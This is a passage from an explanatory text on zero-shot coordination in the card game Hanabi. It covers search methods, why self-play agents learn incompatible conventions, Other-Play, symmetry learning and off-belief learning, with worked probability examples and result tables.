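The second step is the same kind of filtering that BAD does, but it produces Ana's private belief about her own hand, so she can use the cards she sees in Ben's hand. The list can start with nearly 10 million hands, but it usually shrinks quickly.

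The third step lets Ana choose a hint by its likely effect on Ben. Once she has sampled a hand for herself, she can reconstruct everything Ben would see and run a copy of his policy to find out how he would respond, without estimating his beliefs. Because Ben's policy is fixed, she also avoids an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs. He will interpret her new action as if it came from the blueprint, and her simulations include any mistake this causes.

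If both players search, Ben has to reconstruct Ana's search to interpret her action, but he doesn't know which of his possible hands she saw. He therefore repeats her search for each possible hand, using random numbers from a shared seed so that he gets the same results. This often takes too much computation, so Lerer and colleagues let the players postpone the reconstruction until later events have narrowed the possibilities. A player who can't yet work out an accurate belief follows the blueprint. With SmartBot as the blueprint, a game took about 2 hours of processor time when one player searched and 90 hours when both did.

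Adding search for one player to the best two-player SAD agent raised the score from 24.08 to 24.53, and adding it for both raised the score to 24.61. The share of perfect games rose from 56.1% to 71.1% with one player searching and to 75.5% with both. There are no reliable statistics for top human players, but experienced players told the researchers that the best pairs might get a perfect score in 60% to 70% of games when aiming for one.

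Search by one player also helped larger teams, including those that used hat coding:

| Blueprint | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best learned agent | 24.08 | 23.99 | 23.81 | 23.01 |
| The same, with search | 24.53 | 24.61 | 24.49 | 23.91 |
| WTFWThat (hat coding) | 19.45 | 24.20 | 24.83 | 24.89 |
| The same, with search | 22.78 | 24.83 | 24.96 | 24.94 |

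Lerer and colleagues prove that their search can't lower the expected score below the blueprint's, apart from an error that shrinks as the number of simulations grows. The proof requires the searching player's belief to be exact, so the player must know how its partners choose their actions.

### Learning the belief instead of listing it

Listing every possible hand becomes impractical when players hold more cards. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Learned Belief Search*, replaced the list with a second neural network. It takes the player's history as input and predicts the player's own hand one card at a time, from oldest to newest, with each prediction taking the earlier ones into account:

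P(hand | history) = P(card 1 | history) × P(card 2 | card 1, history) × …

The network learns to predict the true hands in games the blueprint plays with itself. During play, the searching agent samples possible hands from the network and discards any that contradict what the agent can see. The simulations also stop early, for example after 16 moves, and the agent uses the blueprint's Q-values to estimate the remaining points.

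In standard two-player Hanabi, learned belief search raised a blueprint's score from 24.08 to 24.48, compared with 24.52 for SPARTA with one searching player. A game took 47 seconds, compared with 215 for SPARTA. When each player held six cards, learned belief search took 42 seconds and SPARTA took 1,747, though learned belief search achieved only about three quarters of SPARTA's gain. With seven cards, SPARTA ran out of memory, while learned belief search improved the score from 23.67 to 24.26.

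Hu and colleagues also compared the learned belief, over 1,000 games, with a belief based only on literal information and with the exact belief that follows from knowing the blueprint. The learned belief predicted the true cards much better than the literal one, so the network had learned to infer cards from the partner's choices as well as from the content of the hints. It was less accurate than the exact belief, especially late in the game. Like the auxiliary task, the learned belief predicts the player's own cards, not what the partner believes.

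### Why the partner's policy has to be known

Both kinds of search use the partner's assumed policy to interpret past actions and predict future ones, so an error in that assumption affects both the belief and the plan.

Lerer and colleagues showed how sensitive search is to assumptions about a partner's policy by letting two SmartBot players search independently, each assuming that the other followed the blueprint. In the unmodified version, a player could rule out every possible hand, so the researchers made the belief update allow for some uncertainty about the partner's policy. Even so, the players averaged about 14 points when they left the blueprint for any apparent improvement, compared with 22.99 for SmartBot without search. Requiring a larger expected gain before leaving the blueprint raised the score to 24.18, slightly below the 24.21 that the team gets when only one player searches.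 These partners shared a blueprint and departed from it only where search favoured another action, whereas a stranger's policy could differ on every turn.

Learned belief search has the same limitation, because its belief network was trained only on blueprint games. It scored 24.34 when both players used it and 24.48 when only one did.

Newer search methods need less compute and play better, but they still rely on self-play. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports new Hanabi records for every team size from two to five with Ataraxos, a program designed mainly for Stratego, a competitive board game with hidden pieces. Ataraxos trains a policy by self-play, trains a belief network on that policy's games and combines the two in search. The researchers note that in Stratego the search estimates what each move would be worth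 in self-play, whoever the opponent is. Relying on that estimate is less risky in a two-player competitive game, where a policy close to equilibrium limits how much any opponent can gain. Hanabi has no such protection, and a partner who uses different conventions can ruin a plan that would have worked in self-play.

An agent can also start from a blueprint that plays more like its likely partners. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) describes a version of SPARTA whose blueprint imitates recorded human play, and whose search is penalized for straying too far from that blueprint. Search greatly improved the self-play score, and the agent predicted people's moves at least as well as the blueprint alone. It still has to assume that its partner follows the blueprint.

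## Why do agents trained with themselves fail with other partners?

BAD, SAD and the search methods all interpret a partner's actions using a policy learned through self-play. Training the same program again with a different random seed can produce a different policy. Pairing agents from separate runs is therefore a mild test of how well they play with unfamiliar partners, and several of the strongest self-play methods fail it.

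### Strong alone, weak together

Bard and colleagues ran an early test with eleven agents. Ten were the best of their independently trained actor-critic agents, which remember the game so far. The eleventh was their best Rainbow agent, which remembers only the last action. Each pair played 1,000 two-player games. The agents averaged 20 points or more with copies of themselves, but their scores fell sharply with other agents, and some got essentially zero with every other partner. The same pattern appeared in four-player games, where one agent joined three copies of another.

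Some of the codes are visible in counts of how often each action followed each other action when an agent played with itself. In one actor-critic agent's games, naming any colour led the partner to discard its fourth card 37% to 45% of the time, though such discards made up only about 10% of all actions. The partner usually played its fifth card after a hint naming rank 1, and its fourth card after a hint naming rank 4. A different actor-critic agent used the choice of colour to show which card to play. If these two agents played together, a hint that one gave to get a card played could lead the other to discard a card.

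The Rainbow agents were an exception, because separate runs arrived at similar strategies. They mostly named ranks, typically to get the newest card played, and gave no special meaning to particular colours. Bard and colleagues suggest two reasons. The agents remember only one action, which leaves them far fewer possible codes to choose from. They also lost nearly every game early in training, which pushed all their value estimates toward zero, so separate runs may in effect have started learning from the same point. Self-play therefore produces incompatible agents when they can learn many different codes and nothing in the training favours one of them.

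The actor-critic agents also failed with SmartBot, a hand-written bot. SmartBot crashed every time because the agents made moves that its rules assume no player would make. After simple fixes, the games finished, but with a score of zero.

SAD agents are the best-known example of this failure. In the Other-Play paper, Hu and colleagues trained twelve of them, with three random seeds for each of four network designs. The agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play, with 10,000 games per pair. In one badly matched pair, an agent named a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took this to mean "play your second card".

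The mixture of network designs probably made the drop larger. For another experiment, the same researchers chose a self-play agent with a high cross-play score from the models that Hu and Foerster had released. It averaged 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. So some self-play agents play fairly well with others trained the same way, and a single cross-play score depends a good deal on which agents the researchers put in the pool.

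### A sound inference from the wrong policy

Suppose Ana and Ben come from different training runs. In Ana's run, naming red means "play your newest card" and naming blue means "don't play it". In Ben's run, the meanings are swapped. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) describes a mismatch of this kind, in which one team signals "play" with blue and another with red. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) mentions a similar code, in which naming blue gets the partner to play the leftmost card.

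No stack has begun. Ana names blue and points to one of Ben's older cards. All that the content tells Ben about his newest card is that it isn't blue. Of the 40 cards in the other four colours, 12 are 1s, so on literal information the card is playable with probability 0.3. (To keep the numbers simple, this leaves the cards in Ana's hand out of the count.)

Ben now considers why Ana named blue. Say that in his training run, players named blue in 60% of the situations where the newest card was playable and in 1% of those where it wasn't. Bayes' rule gives

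0.6 × 0.3 / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 0.7) = 0.96

In Ana's run, the two percentages were the other way round, so the correct calculation is

0.01 × 0.3 / (0.01 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.007

The same numbers apply with the roles reversed when she names red:

| Ana names | Ben's belief that his newest card is playable | The correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 96% | 0.7% |
| Red | 0.7% | 96% |

Ben's arithmetic is right, and he correctly interprets what a partner from his own training run would have meant. But after a blue hint he plays the card and almost always loses a life, and three such losses end the game. After a red hint he keeps a card he should have played, which wastes the hint token.

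A vaguer convention would do less damage. If players in Ben's run named blue only ten times as readily for a playable card, instead of sixty times, he would put the chance that his card is playable at 81%, as in the green-card example, when the correct figure would be 4%. A sharper convention earns more points between partners who share it, but it makes a partner who doesn't share it more confidently wrong. Self-play rewards sharper conventions because it only pairs agents with partners who share them.

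Ben could notice the problem if he allowed for the possibility that Ana was using a different code. Suppose he started 99% sure that she used his code and gave the swapped one a 1% chance. A blue hint for an unplayable card is 60 times as likely under the swapped code, so one failed play would raise that code's probability to 38%, and a second would raise it to 97%. By then the team would have one life left. In principle, a recurrent network could learn to do something like this, but a partner in self-play never uses a different code, so training doesn't reward it. Bard and colleagues recommend letting an agent watch ten games played by its future teammates before it joins them, but neither type of agent in their own test was built to use such games.

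### Why separate runs settle on different codes

Separate training runs can end in incompatible habits. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* with two robots heading toward each other. Each can swerve left, swerve right or slow down. Robots trained with themselves learn to swerve to one side, but the side is a matter of chance, so robots from different runs crash half the time.

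Hanabi's five colours are interchangeable, and there are 5! = 120 ways to rearrange their names. If we rename the colours throughout a trained agent's policy, the new agent scores exactly as well with itself as the old one did. Training based only on the self-play score therefore doesn't favour either version, and which one emerges depends on the random starting point and chance in early games. If BAD is equally likely to settle on any pair of colours to mean "play your newest card", two runs will agree on the pair one time in ten.

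### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues designed Other-Play to remove this kind of accident from training. It uses the *symmetries* of a game, the ways of relabelling its states, actions and observations that leave the rules unchanged. Corresponding moves must earn the same reward and lead to corresponding outcomes and observations with the same probabilities. Swapping red and blue throughout Hanabi is a symmetry, but swapping 1s and 5s isn't, because the stacks go up from 1 and the deck has more 1s than 5s.

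Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest expected score, *J*(π₁, π₂), where π₁ is the first player's policy and π₂ the second's. Other-Play relabels one of them at random:

maximise the average over φ of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂))

Here φ (phi) is a symmetry, and every symmetry is equally likely. The agent still trains with itself, but its partner might be any relabelled version of it.

The difference is easy to calculate in the lever game, which has nine levers worth 1 point and one worth 0.9. Its symmetries are the ways of shuffling the nine 1-point levers. If an agent always pulls the same one of the nine, a randomly relabelled partner pulls that lever only one time in nine, so the policy is worth 1/9, or about 0.11. No shuffle moves the 0.9 lever, so always pulling it is worth the full 0.9. Hu and colleagues trained 30 agents with each method. The self-play agents scored 1 point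 with themselves but failed with one another, while the Other-Play agents scored 0.9 in both cases.

A randomly relabelled copy of an agent is a good substitute for a stranger because relabelling one player at random gives the same average score as relabelling each player independently. This is true because relabelling both players in the same way leaves the game unchanged except for the names, and applying one random relabelling on top of another gives a random relabelling, with every symmetry equally likely. Two developers who can't agree on names for the levers are like two independently relabelled players, since each one's choice of names is random as far as the other can tell.

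Hu and colleagues argue from this that if your partner's developer uses Other-Play, you can't do better than to use it too, and that no other pair of methods that is stable in this sense scores higher. Their argument assumes that developers share no labels and that someone has told the program what the symmetries are. It also relies on an unstated assumption that Treutlein and colleagues later found to be false.

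For Hanabi, the researchers used the 120 rearrangements of the colours. At the start of every training game, each agent draws one at random and applies it to everything it sees and does in that game. Suppose Ben sees blue wherever Ana sees red. When she gives a red hint about a red card, he sees a blue hint about a blue card, and the matching stack also looks blue to him, so he still learns that the card belongs on that stack. But he can't learn a code that depends on a particular colour, such as "red means play your newest card", because Ana's red reaches him as blue in one game and yellow in the next.

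The twelve SAD agents were one of four groups of twelve. The other groups added Other-Play, the auxiliary task of predicting one's own cards, or both:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

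The methods' self-play scores are within 0.16 points of each other, but their cross-play scores span almost 20 points. Someone comparing the methods only by self-play would not have seen this difference.

The auxiliary task alone helped more than Other-Play did, although it doesn't involve symmetry. Hu and colleagues think it encourages agents to act on literal information and on predictions they are confident about, which agents from different runs share. The effect of Other-Play depended on the size of the network. Agents with the simplest design cooperated almost perfectly with agents from other runs, but as the networks became more complicated, different strategies emerged and cross-play scores dropped.

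A decent cross-play score doesn't prove that agents have stopped using private codes, either. The researchers also trained two populations of four agents, in which each agent learned by playing with several others. Agents scored about 23.4 with partners from their own population and about 20 with partners from the other. Yet the two populations used colour hints in very different ways, and both gave particular colours arbitrary meanings. They could still play together fairly well because they rarely gave colour hints.

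### Codes that survive relabelling

Other-Play removes only the codes that its list of symmetries covers. The least compatible of the SAD agents trained with it used *every* colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". This rule stays the same however the colours are renamed, so the training objective does not penalise it. It is just as arbitrary as the red and yellow code, since nothing in the hint's content points to the fifth card rather than the third or fourth. Other-Play also leaves codes based on ranks in place, because the five ranks play different roles in the game and are not interchangeable.

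The later paper *Off-Belief Learning* introduces a different way to keep arbitrary codes out of training. As a baseline, Hu and colleagues reran Other-Play with a newer network and the auxiliary task. They trained five agents and tested them with three kinds of partner. "Rank Bot" is one of the five Other-Play agents. It got its name because Other-Play in Hanabi consistently ended up using ranks to tell a partner to play a card. "Color Bot" is roughly its counterpart for colours, produced by adding a bonus for colour hints early in training. "Clone Bot" learned to imitate people from records of games on an online board-game site, so it serves as a proxy for human players.

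| Partner | SAD | Other-Play |
|---|---|---|
| Itself | 23.97 | 24.14 |
| Other runs of the same method | 2.52 | 21.77 |
| Rank Bot | 7.29 | 22.81 |
| Color Bot | 0.18 | 4.05 |
| Clone Bot (human proxy) | 0.83 | 8.55 |

The SAD column comes from the twelve older agents, which have mixed designs, so the researchers warn against comparing the two columns directly. Taken by itself, the Other-Play column shows that agents score just over 2 points lower with one another than with themselves, and about 18 points lower still with a partner that prefers colours to ranks. With the human proxy, they score about a third of what they score with themselves.

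Rank Bot's figure is little evidence of how the agents play with strangers, since Rank Bot is one of the group. Color Bot's is more informative, because Color Bot has the same general approach as Rank Bot and differs mainly in the type of hint it uses to mean "play". When the 2020 researchers played with one of their own Other-Play agents, they noticed that it tended to use colour hints to tell its partner to *save* a card, or to prepare for a rank hint that would identify the card. If the 2021 agents did something similar, they would have held the cards that Color Bot was telling them to play. This would be the same kind of mismatch as in the red and blue example, but between whole types of hint instead of single colours.

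The agents therefore agree with one another partly because they share a bias. Other-Play makes it hard to build a code out of colours but not out of ranks, so separate runs tend to settle on ranks. This counts as success under Hu and colleagues' original definition of zero-shot coordination, in which everyone uses the same method. But a person, or an agent built another way, has no reason to share the preference for ranks. Other-Play agents still did less badly than SAD agents in all of these pairings, and they did better in a small test with people.

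Three-player games were harder for the agents even when they played with each other. Other-Play's cross-play score fell to 17.36. It scored 12.18 with Clone Bot, though Clone Bot itself limits that score, since three copies of it average only 17.46.

### Equally good and still incompatible

Treutlein and colleagues found a problem that would remain even if the program had a complete list of symmetries. Hu and colleagues' proof assumes that only one policy maximises the Other-Play objective. If several do, two developers can both follow the method and still end up with incompatible policies.

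*Label-free coordination* is an exact formulation of the problem of coordinating without labels. Several developers each receive the same game with randomly chosen labels, train a complete team on it and keep one member. These members then play together in the original game. The best training method is the one with the highest expected score when all developers use it.

Their counterexample is a lever game with two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players earn 1 point if they pull the same lever and lose 1 point if they don't. After the first round, each sees what the other did. Since the levers are interchangeable, the players can only guess in the first round, and they match half the time. Once they have matched, they have something in common to build on, and there are two ways to use it:

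- *Repeat*: both pull the same lever again.
- *Switch*: both move to the other lever.

If the first round failed, the players guess again. When both players use the same policy, they average 0 in the first round and 0.5 in the second, and both policies are optimal under Other-Play. But when a repeater meets a switcher, a match in the first round guarantees a mismatch in the second, and they average −0.5 in total. In the researchers' experiments, Other-Play learned both policies equally well. Half the pairs therefore average 0.5 and half average −0.5, so the expected score between independent runs is zero, the same as guessing in both rounds.

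Relabelling can't help here, because the two policies differ in how the second pull relates to the first, and swapping the levers turns a repeater into another repeater. For a similar reason, Other-Play doesn't prevent agents from adopting the fifth-card code in Hanabi. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that ties of this kind, rather than a failure of training to find the best policy, may explain why SAD with Other-Play scored more than 8 points lower in cross-play than in self-play. They tested only small lever games, so for Hanabi this remains a conjecture. It is compatible with the finding that the simplest networks agreed almost perfectly, since a simpler network may be able to reach fewer of the competing solutions.

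Treutlein and colleagues' remedy is *Other-Play with tie-breaking*. A developer trains several policies with Other-Play, gives each one a number using a rule that all the developers share, and keeps the policy with the highest number. The rule must not depend on names, so the program first rewrites each game's record, replacing whatever appears first with 0, the next new item with 1, and so on. If a pair matched in the first round, "repeat" becomes 0, 0 and "switch" becomes 0, 1, whichever levers the players pulled. A neural network with fixed random weights converts these records into numbers, and the policy's number is their average over many games. They prove that this method is optimal for label-free coordination. In two lever games, with up to 32 policies to choose from in each run, it came close to the best possible cross-play score.

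They then object to their own solution because the random network has no merit beyond the fact that everybody uses the same one. Developers who can agree on it could about as well have agreed that red means "play", which is the sort of agreement zero-shot coordination was meant to rule out. Some tie-breaks are less arbitrary. "Repeat what worked" is simpler than "switch", and two people might both choose it without discussion. But the formal problem rewards any shared rule, even if it isn't sensible.

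In another game, the researchers gave one of the two players an extra task in a third round, so that the players could be told apart. If the players don't match in the first round, the optimal plan is now for one particular player to change levers while the other stays put, which guarantees a match. But nothing about the game suggests which player should change, so they don't even have a sensible tie-break. The researchers would prefer both players to choose at random then, but no optimal solution to the formal problem has them do so, because guessing scores less than a shared plan.

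They conclude that the problem should be restated so that developers can share high-level ideas about how to train agents, but not code, parameters or random seeds. They concede that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague, and they offer no formal version. Lewis's account of convention has the same difficulty, because a rule for choosing among conventions may itself have equally good alternatives.

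### Learning which policies are interchangeable

Two later lines of work keep Other-Play's basic approach but change how it uses symmetry. One builds the symmetry into the network, so the agent doesn't have to learn it in training. A network is *equivariant* if relabelling its inputs relabels its outputs in the same way. If an agent with such a network would name red for a certain hand, it must name blue for the same hand with red and blue exchanged, so it can't give red a private meaning. Muglich and colleagues credit earlier equivariant networks with improving zero-shot coordination.

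Averaging a trained agent's action probabilities over all the relabelled versions of its policy removes its colour code. When Muglich and colleagues did this with self-play agents in Hanabi, the median cross-play score rose from 0.12 to 0.14. The agents already depended on the code, so removing it left nothing useful. Agents need to be kept from relying on such a code while they are learning, so that they can find another way to communicate.

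*Expected Return Symmetries* mainly proposes widening the set of symmetries. An ordinary symmetry must preserve all the rules of the game, but an *expected return symmetry* only has to turn every optimal self-play policy into another optimal self-play policy. All ordinary symmetries qualify, and so do some relabellings that change the course of the game but not the best teams' expected score. In a small example, two players must choose the same one of two actions. Matching on the first action scores a point at once, while matching on the second leads to the same total by a different path. Swapping the actions does not preserve the rules, so ordinary Other-Play treats them as different, even though two separately trained teams could easily settle on different ones. The wider definition counts the swap as a symmetry, so agents trained with it learn to prepare for it.

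The definition applies to policies that occasionally try inferior actions but are more likely to choose better ones. Without this condition, a relabelling could be sensible in the situations that optimal players normally reach but arbitrary elsewhere.

Nobody has to supply these symmetries in advance. In Hanabi, each agent in the study found its own, as follows:

1. It trained six policies by self-play, from different random seeds, and then froze them.
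2. It picked a pair of actions to swap, and trained a small network to relabel the observations so that the frozen policies still scored well after the swap. It did this for 64 randomly chosen pairs.
3. It kept the 11 relabellings that best preserved the score.
4. It trained five new policies with Other-Play, using these 11 relabellings in place of the 120 rearrangements of colours, and entered the best one in cross-play.

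Five agents went through this process independently. Muglich and colleagues compared them with five self-play agents and five that used ordinary Other-Play with all the colour symmetries:

| Training method | Self-play | Mean cross-play | Median cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.04 | 4.02 | 0.12 |
| Other-Play with colour symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 | 8.14 |
| Other-Play with learned symmetries | 23.74 | 21.64 | 22.03 |

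The gap between the mean and the median in the first row suggests that a typical pair of self-play agents scores close to zero and that a few compatible pairs account for most of the average. With learned symmetries, agents score 0.3 points lower in self-play and more than 17 points higher in cross-play.

The gain over ordinary Other-Play is 13 points, but the baseline is weak. The same method with the same colour symmetries scored 21.77 in the 2021 rerun and 22.07 in the original paper when the agents also had the auxiliary task, and 15.32 without it. Those agents also used a different learning algorithm from the newer ones. Learned symmetries only bring the newer agents to about the level that Other-Play had already reached with the auxiliary task. The advance is that nobody had to specify that Hanabi's colours are interchangeable.

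Learned symmetries can lower self-play scores much more in other games. In Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game, they raised the mean cross-play score from 6.74 to 15.8 but lowered the self-play score from about 162 to about 28.

Muglich and colleagues note that the method doesn't resolve the tie between repeating and switching in the two-lever game, because no one-to-one relabelling of actions and observations turns a repeater into a switcher. Adding a third lever removes the tie. After a match, repeating is the only choice that both players can single out, since two other levers remain, and after a mismatch both can move to the lever that neither has pulled. With 1 point for a match and nothing for a mismatch, the best policy averages 4/3 points. All five agents in that experiment learned exactly the six rearrangements of the levers.

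The learned symmetries also depend heavily on the policies that an agent starts from. If all six of its self-play runs share a habit, nothing in the process reveals that another agent might lack it. The Hanabi scores come from pairs within each group of five, where every agent used the same method. Other-Play also scored well on that test in 2021, before its agents were paired with partners that named colours.

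## Can an agent be trained to read only what an action literally says?

Other-Play makes colour codes useless by shuffling the colours, but a rule such as "any colour hint means play your fifth card" still works however the colours are shuffled. Off-belief learning (OBL) instead has a player in training treat all of its partner's past moves as random. A red hint still shows which cards are red, because the rules guarantee it, but the player infers nothing from the partner's decision to give it. This prevents the fifth-card rule and any other private code from forming, including codes that researchers didn't anticipate.

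### One policy for the past, another for the future

A player who expected her partner to move randomly for the rest of the game would have no reason to give him useful hints. Hu and colleagues therefore treat past and future moves differently. OBL starts from a fixed *base policy*, π₀, and learns a new policy, π₁. When a player evaluates an action, she assumes that everyone has followed π₀ until now and will follow π₁ from now on.

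Let *o* be everything the player has observed, and let *g* be one complete account of the game that fits *o*, including the cards she can't see. The value of action *a* is

Q(*a* | *o*) = Σ *B*₀(*g* | *o*) × [*R*(*g*, *a*) + *V*₁(*g*, *a*)]

The sum runs over every possible *g*. *B*₀(*g* | *o*) is the probability of *g* if π₀ had produced all the past actions. *R* is the number of points the action scores immediately, and *V*₁ is the average number scored afterwards if everyone follows π₁. Hu and colleagues call this a *counterfactual* value because it assumes a different past from the one that led to the player's situation.

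A softmax function then turns the values into action probabilities:

π₁(*a* | *o*) = exp(Q(*a* | *o*) / *T*) / Σ exp(Q(*a*′ | *o*) / *T*)

The sum in the denominator is over all legal actions *a*′. *T* is the *temperature*. When *T* is close to zero, the player nearly always takes the action with the highest value. When it is large, she spreads her choices more evenly. Actions with equal values get equal probabilities at any temperature. Together, the two formulas make up the OBL operator, which turns π₀ into π₁.

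In Hu and colleagues' level 1, π₀ picks uniformly at random among the legal actions. Each higher level uses the policy from the level below as π₀.

### The cat-and-dog game

Hu and colleagues illustrate the method with a game of two moves. Ana sees an animal, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. A barrier hides it from Ben. Ana has three kinds of move:

- She can bail out, which ends the game with 1 point for the team.
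- She can switch a light on or leave it off, at no cost. Ben sees the light but not the animal.
- She can remove the barrier, which costs 5 points and lets Ben see the animal.

If the game continues, Ben can either bail out for 0.5 points or guess the animal, which earns 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong.

Self-play leads agents to use the light as a code, because doing so earns the full 10 points. "On" can mean cat or dog, and nothing in training makes separate runs settle on the same meaning. Two agents score +10 if their codes match and −10 if their codes are opposite. If both codes are equally common, agents paired across runs average zero, which is less than Ana would have got by bailing out.

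Training against a random partner avoids the code, but it also gives Ana no reason to communicate. A random Ben guesses cat, guesses dog or bails out with equal probability, whatever he has seen, so his move is worth (10 − 10 + 0.5) / 3, or about 0.17 points. Removing the barrier subtracts 5 points and gives Ben information he won't use, so the team averages −4.83. If Ana uses the light instead, the team averages 0.17. Her best response is to bail out for 1 point.

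Under OBL, Ben treats Ana's move as random but plays sensibly himself. A random Ana would switch on the light as often for a cat as for a dog, so after seeing the light he still gives each animal a probability of 50%. A guess is then worth 0 on average, so he bails out for 0.5. If the barrier is gone, he sees the animal and earns 10. Ana expects Ben to behave this way, so she removes the barrier, which is worth 10 − 5 = 5, compared with 1 for bailing out and 0.5 for switching on the light.

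| Training method | Past actions attributed to | Future actions expected from | Ana's choice | Score between separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | The policy being learned | The policy being learned | Uses the light | +10 or −10 |
| Best response to a random partner | A random partner | A random partner | Bails out | 1 |
| Off-belief learning | A random policy | The policy being learned | Removes the barrier | 5 |

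These choices are for a temperature near zero. If both players use a temperature of 1, Ana removes the barrier about 97% of the time. At a temperature of 5, she removes it only 38% of the time, partly because Ben also plays less reliably.

Meta AI's *Teaching AI to be more collaborative with humans* (2022), a plain-language account by three of the researchers, describes how an existing code disappears in a similar game. Suppose the sender starts with a code that assigns a number to each colour. The receiver's interpretation changes first. He acts as if the numbers came from a random sender, so he guesses reliably only when she pays to show him the card. Sending numbers therefore gains her nothing, and she eventually stops.

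Other-Play would also remove the barrier here if its designers specified that cats and dogs are interchangeable. Signaling the animal with the light earns nothing on average when the partner may read the code with the two animals swapped. OBL also chooses to remove the barrier, but doesn't need a list of symmetries.

Today's language models often miss the strategy that guarantees 5 points in this game. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, gave models a written description of the game and told them to play well with independently developed partners. Pairs of different models scored well below 5 points. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, but still switched on the light to mean "cat". Its partner, GPT-5.2, interpreted the light as naturally meaning "dog".

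Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the OBL solution. They removed the barrier when playing first and bailed out if they saw a light when playing second. More capable models weren't reliably better. A short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions made the models in this game remove the barrier consistently.

### What the theorems guarantee

Hu and colleagues prove that the definition of π₁ has exactly one solution for any given base policy and any fixed temperature above zero, even though π₁ and the values depend on each other.

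The proof works backward from the end of the game. No turns follow the last possible one, so an action's value there depends only on the rewards and on beliefs computed from π₀, and the softmax then fixes the policy for that turn. On the turn before, the value also depends on the last turn's policy, which is already fixed, and so on back to the first move. Self-play has no such starting point, because Ben's interpretation of the light depends on Ana's code and her best code depends on his interpretation. Two different codes both satisfy these conditions.

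With a temperature above zero, the softmax gives equally good actions the same probability. If the agent instead always took the best action, two runs could break ties differently.

The argument also requires players to take turns. Suppose two players choose between two identical levers at the same moment and earn a point if they match. The value of each lever depends on what π₁ does on that same move, which the backward calculation has not yet determined. At any temperature below 0.5, the formulas have three solutions: both players mostly pull left, both mostly pull right, or both choose evenly.

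A second theorem guarantees that two copies of π₁ score at least as well together as two copies of π₀, apart from a possible loss that disappears as the temperature approaches zero. The cat-and-dog game shows why. If both players act at random, with Ana picking evenly among bailing out, light on, light off and removing the barrier, they average −0.875 points. If Ben switches to π₁ while Ana stays random, his beliefs about her are correct, so his choices can only help, and the average rises to 1.75. If Ana then switches too, she correctly expects Ben to follow π₁, and the score rises to 5. The same replacement works in any turn-based game, one turn at a time from the last to the first. The guarantee is weak for level 1 in Hanabi because random players score close to zero.

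The theorem most relevant to conventions covers base policies that ignore private information. The actions of such a policy are equally likely whatever the hidden cards are, so beliefs updated from them by Bayes' rule contain only literal information. As the temperature approaches zero, OBL then produces an *optimal grounded policy*, which on every turn takes the action that is best given literal beliefs and the assumption that everyone will continue to play this way.

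Hanabi doesn't quite meet this condition, because the set of legal hints depends on the partner's cards. Suppose Ana chooses at random among her legal actions and can play or discard any of her five cards. If Ben's hand contains only two colours and two ranks, she has 14 legal actions and hints green with probability 1/14. If his hand contains all five colours and all five ranks, she has 20 and hints green with probability 1/20. A green hint from Ana is therefore weak evidence that Ben's hand repeats colours or ranks, though the effect was negligible in the simulations by Fukushima and colleagues.

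"Optimal" in the theorem also has a narrower meaning than "best with a stranger". In a turn-based version of the lever game, nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9, and the second player pulls without seeing the first player's choice. The second player treats the first pull as random, so he expects 0.1 points from each 1-point lever and 0.09 from the 0.9-point lever. He picks one of the nine 1-point levers at random. The first player expects this and does the same. They match one time in nine and average 0.11 points, whereas Other-Play earns 0.9 by choosing the 0.9-point lever. To single out that lever, the second player must reason about how the first would have chosen, which level 1 rules out.

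### Training a literal reader for Hanabi

Nobody can add up the value formula over every possible deal in Hanabi, so Hu and colleagues estimate it from samples. Cui, Hu and colleagues, in *Off-Team Learning*, describe the procedure in detail. For level 1, it works as follows:

1. Random players play many games. A *belief network*, like the one in learned belief search, learns from these games to predict a player's own hand.
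2. Two copies of the current policy, π₁, play a game. On each turn, the program makes an imaginary copy of the game. Say it is Ben's turn.
3. The belief network draws a hand that Ben could hold if every earlier action had been random. The program checks it against what the hints have made public and puts it in place of Ben's real hand in the copy.
4. In the copy, Ben acts, and then Ana sees the result, including his imaginary hand, and replies according to π₁. Hu and colleagues call this a *fictitious transition*.
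5. The program computes a learning target from the copy and adjusts the value of Ben's action toward it.
6. The real game continues with Ben's real hand, and the program repeats the process on the next turn.

The learning target is

*r* + γ*r*′ + γ² × (highest Q at Ben's next turn in the copy)

where *r* is what Ben's action scores, *r*′ is what Ana's reply scores, and γ slightly discounts later points. The real games supply the situations in which the players find themselves, and the imaginary copies determine which actions look good in them.

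In the blue code from the earlier example, Ana names blue to tell Ben to play his newest card, and 96% of such cards are playable. An ordinary learner that tries the play succeeds 96% of the time, so its estimate of the play's value rises. In the imaginary copy, Ben's newest card is drawn from the literal distribution, in which 30% of the candidates are playable. The play then fails 70% of the time in training, even if Ana gives the signal perfectly, so Ben doesn't learn to respond to it.

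On Ana's own turns, the program replaces her hand but keeps Ben's, because she can see his cards. Her target includes the points from Ben's reply. If she names blue and he ignores the code, the hint adds nothing to her target. If she names a rank that makes one of his cards certainly playable, he plays it in the copy and the target goes up. She therefore learns to give hints that Ben can act on from their content alone.

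The proof of uniqueness doesn't strictly cover the trained agents, because the target in this version uses the highest-valued action at the next turn instead of the theorem's softmax, and the network only approximates the values. Cross-play is therefore needed to test whether separate runs agree.

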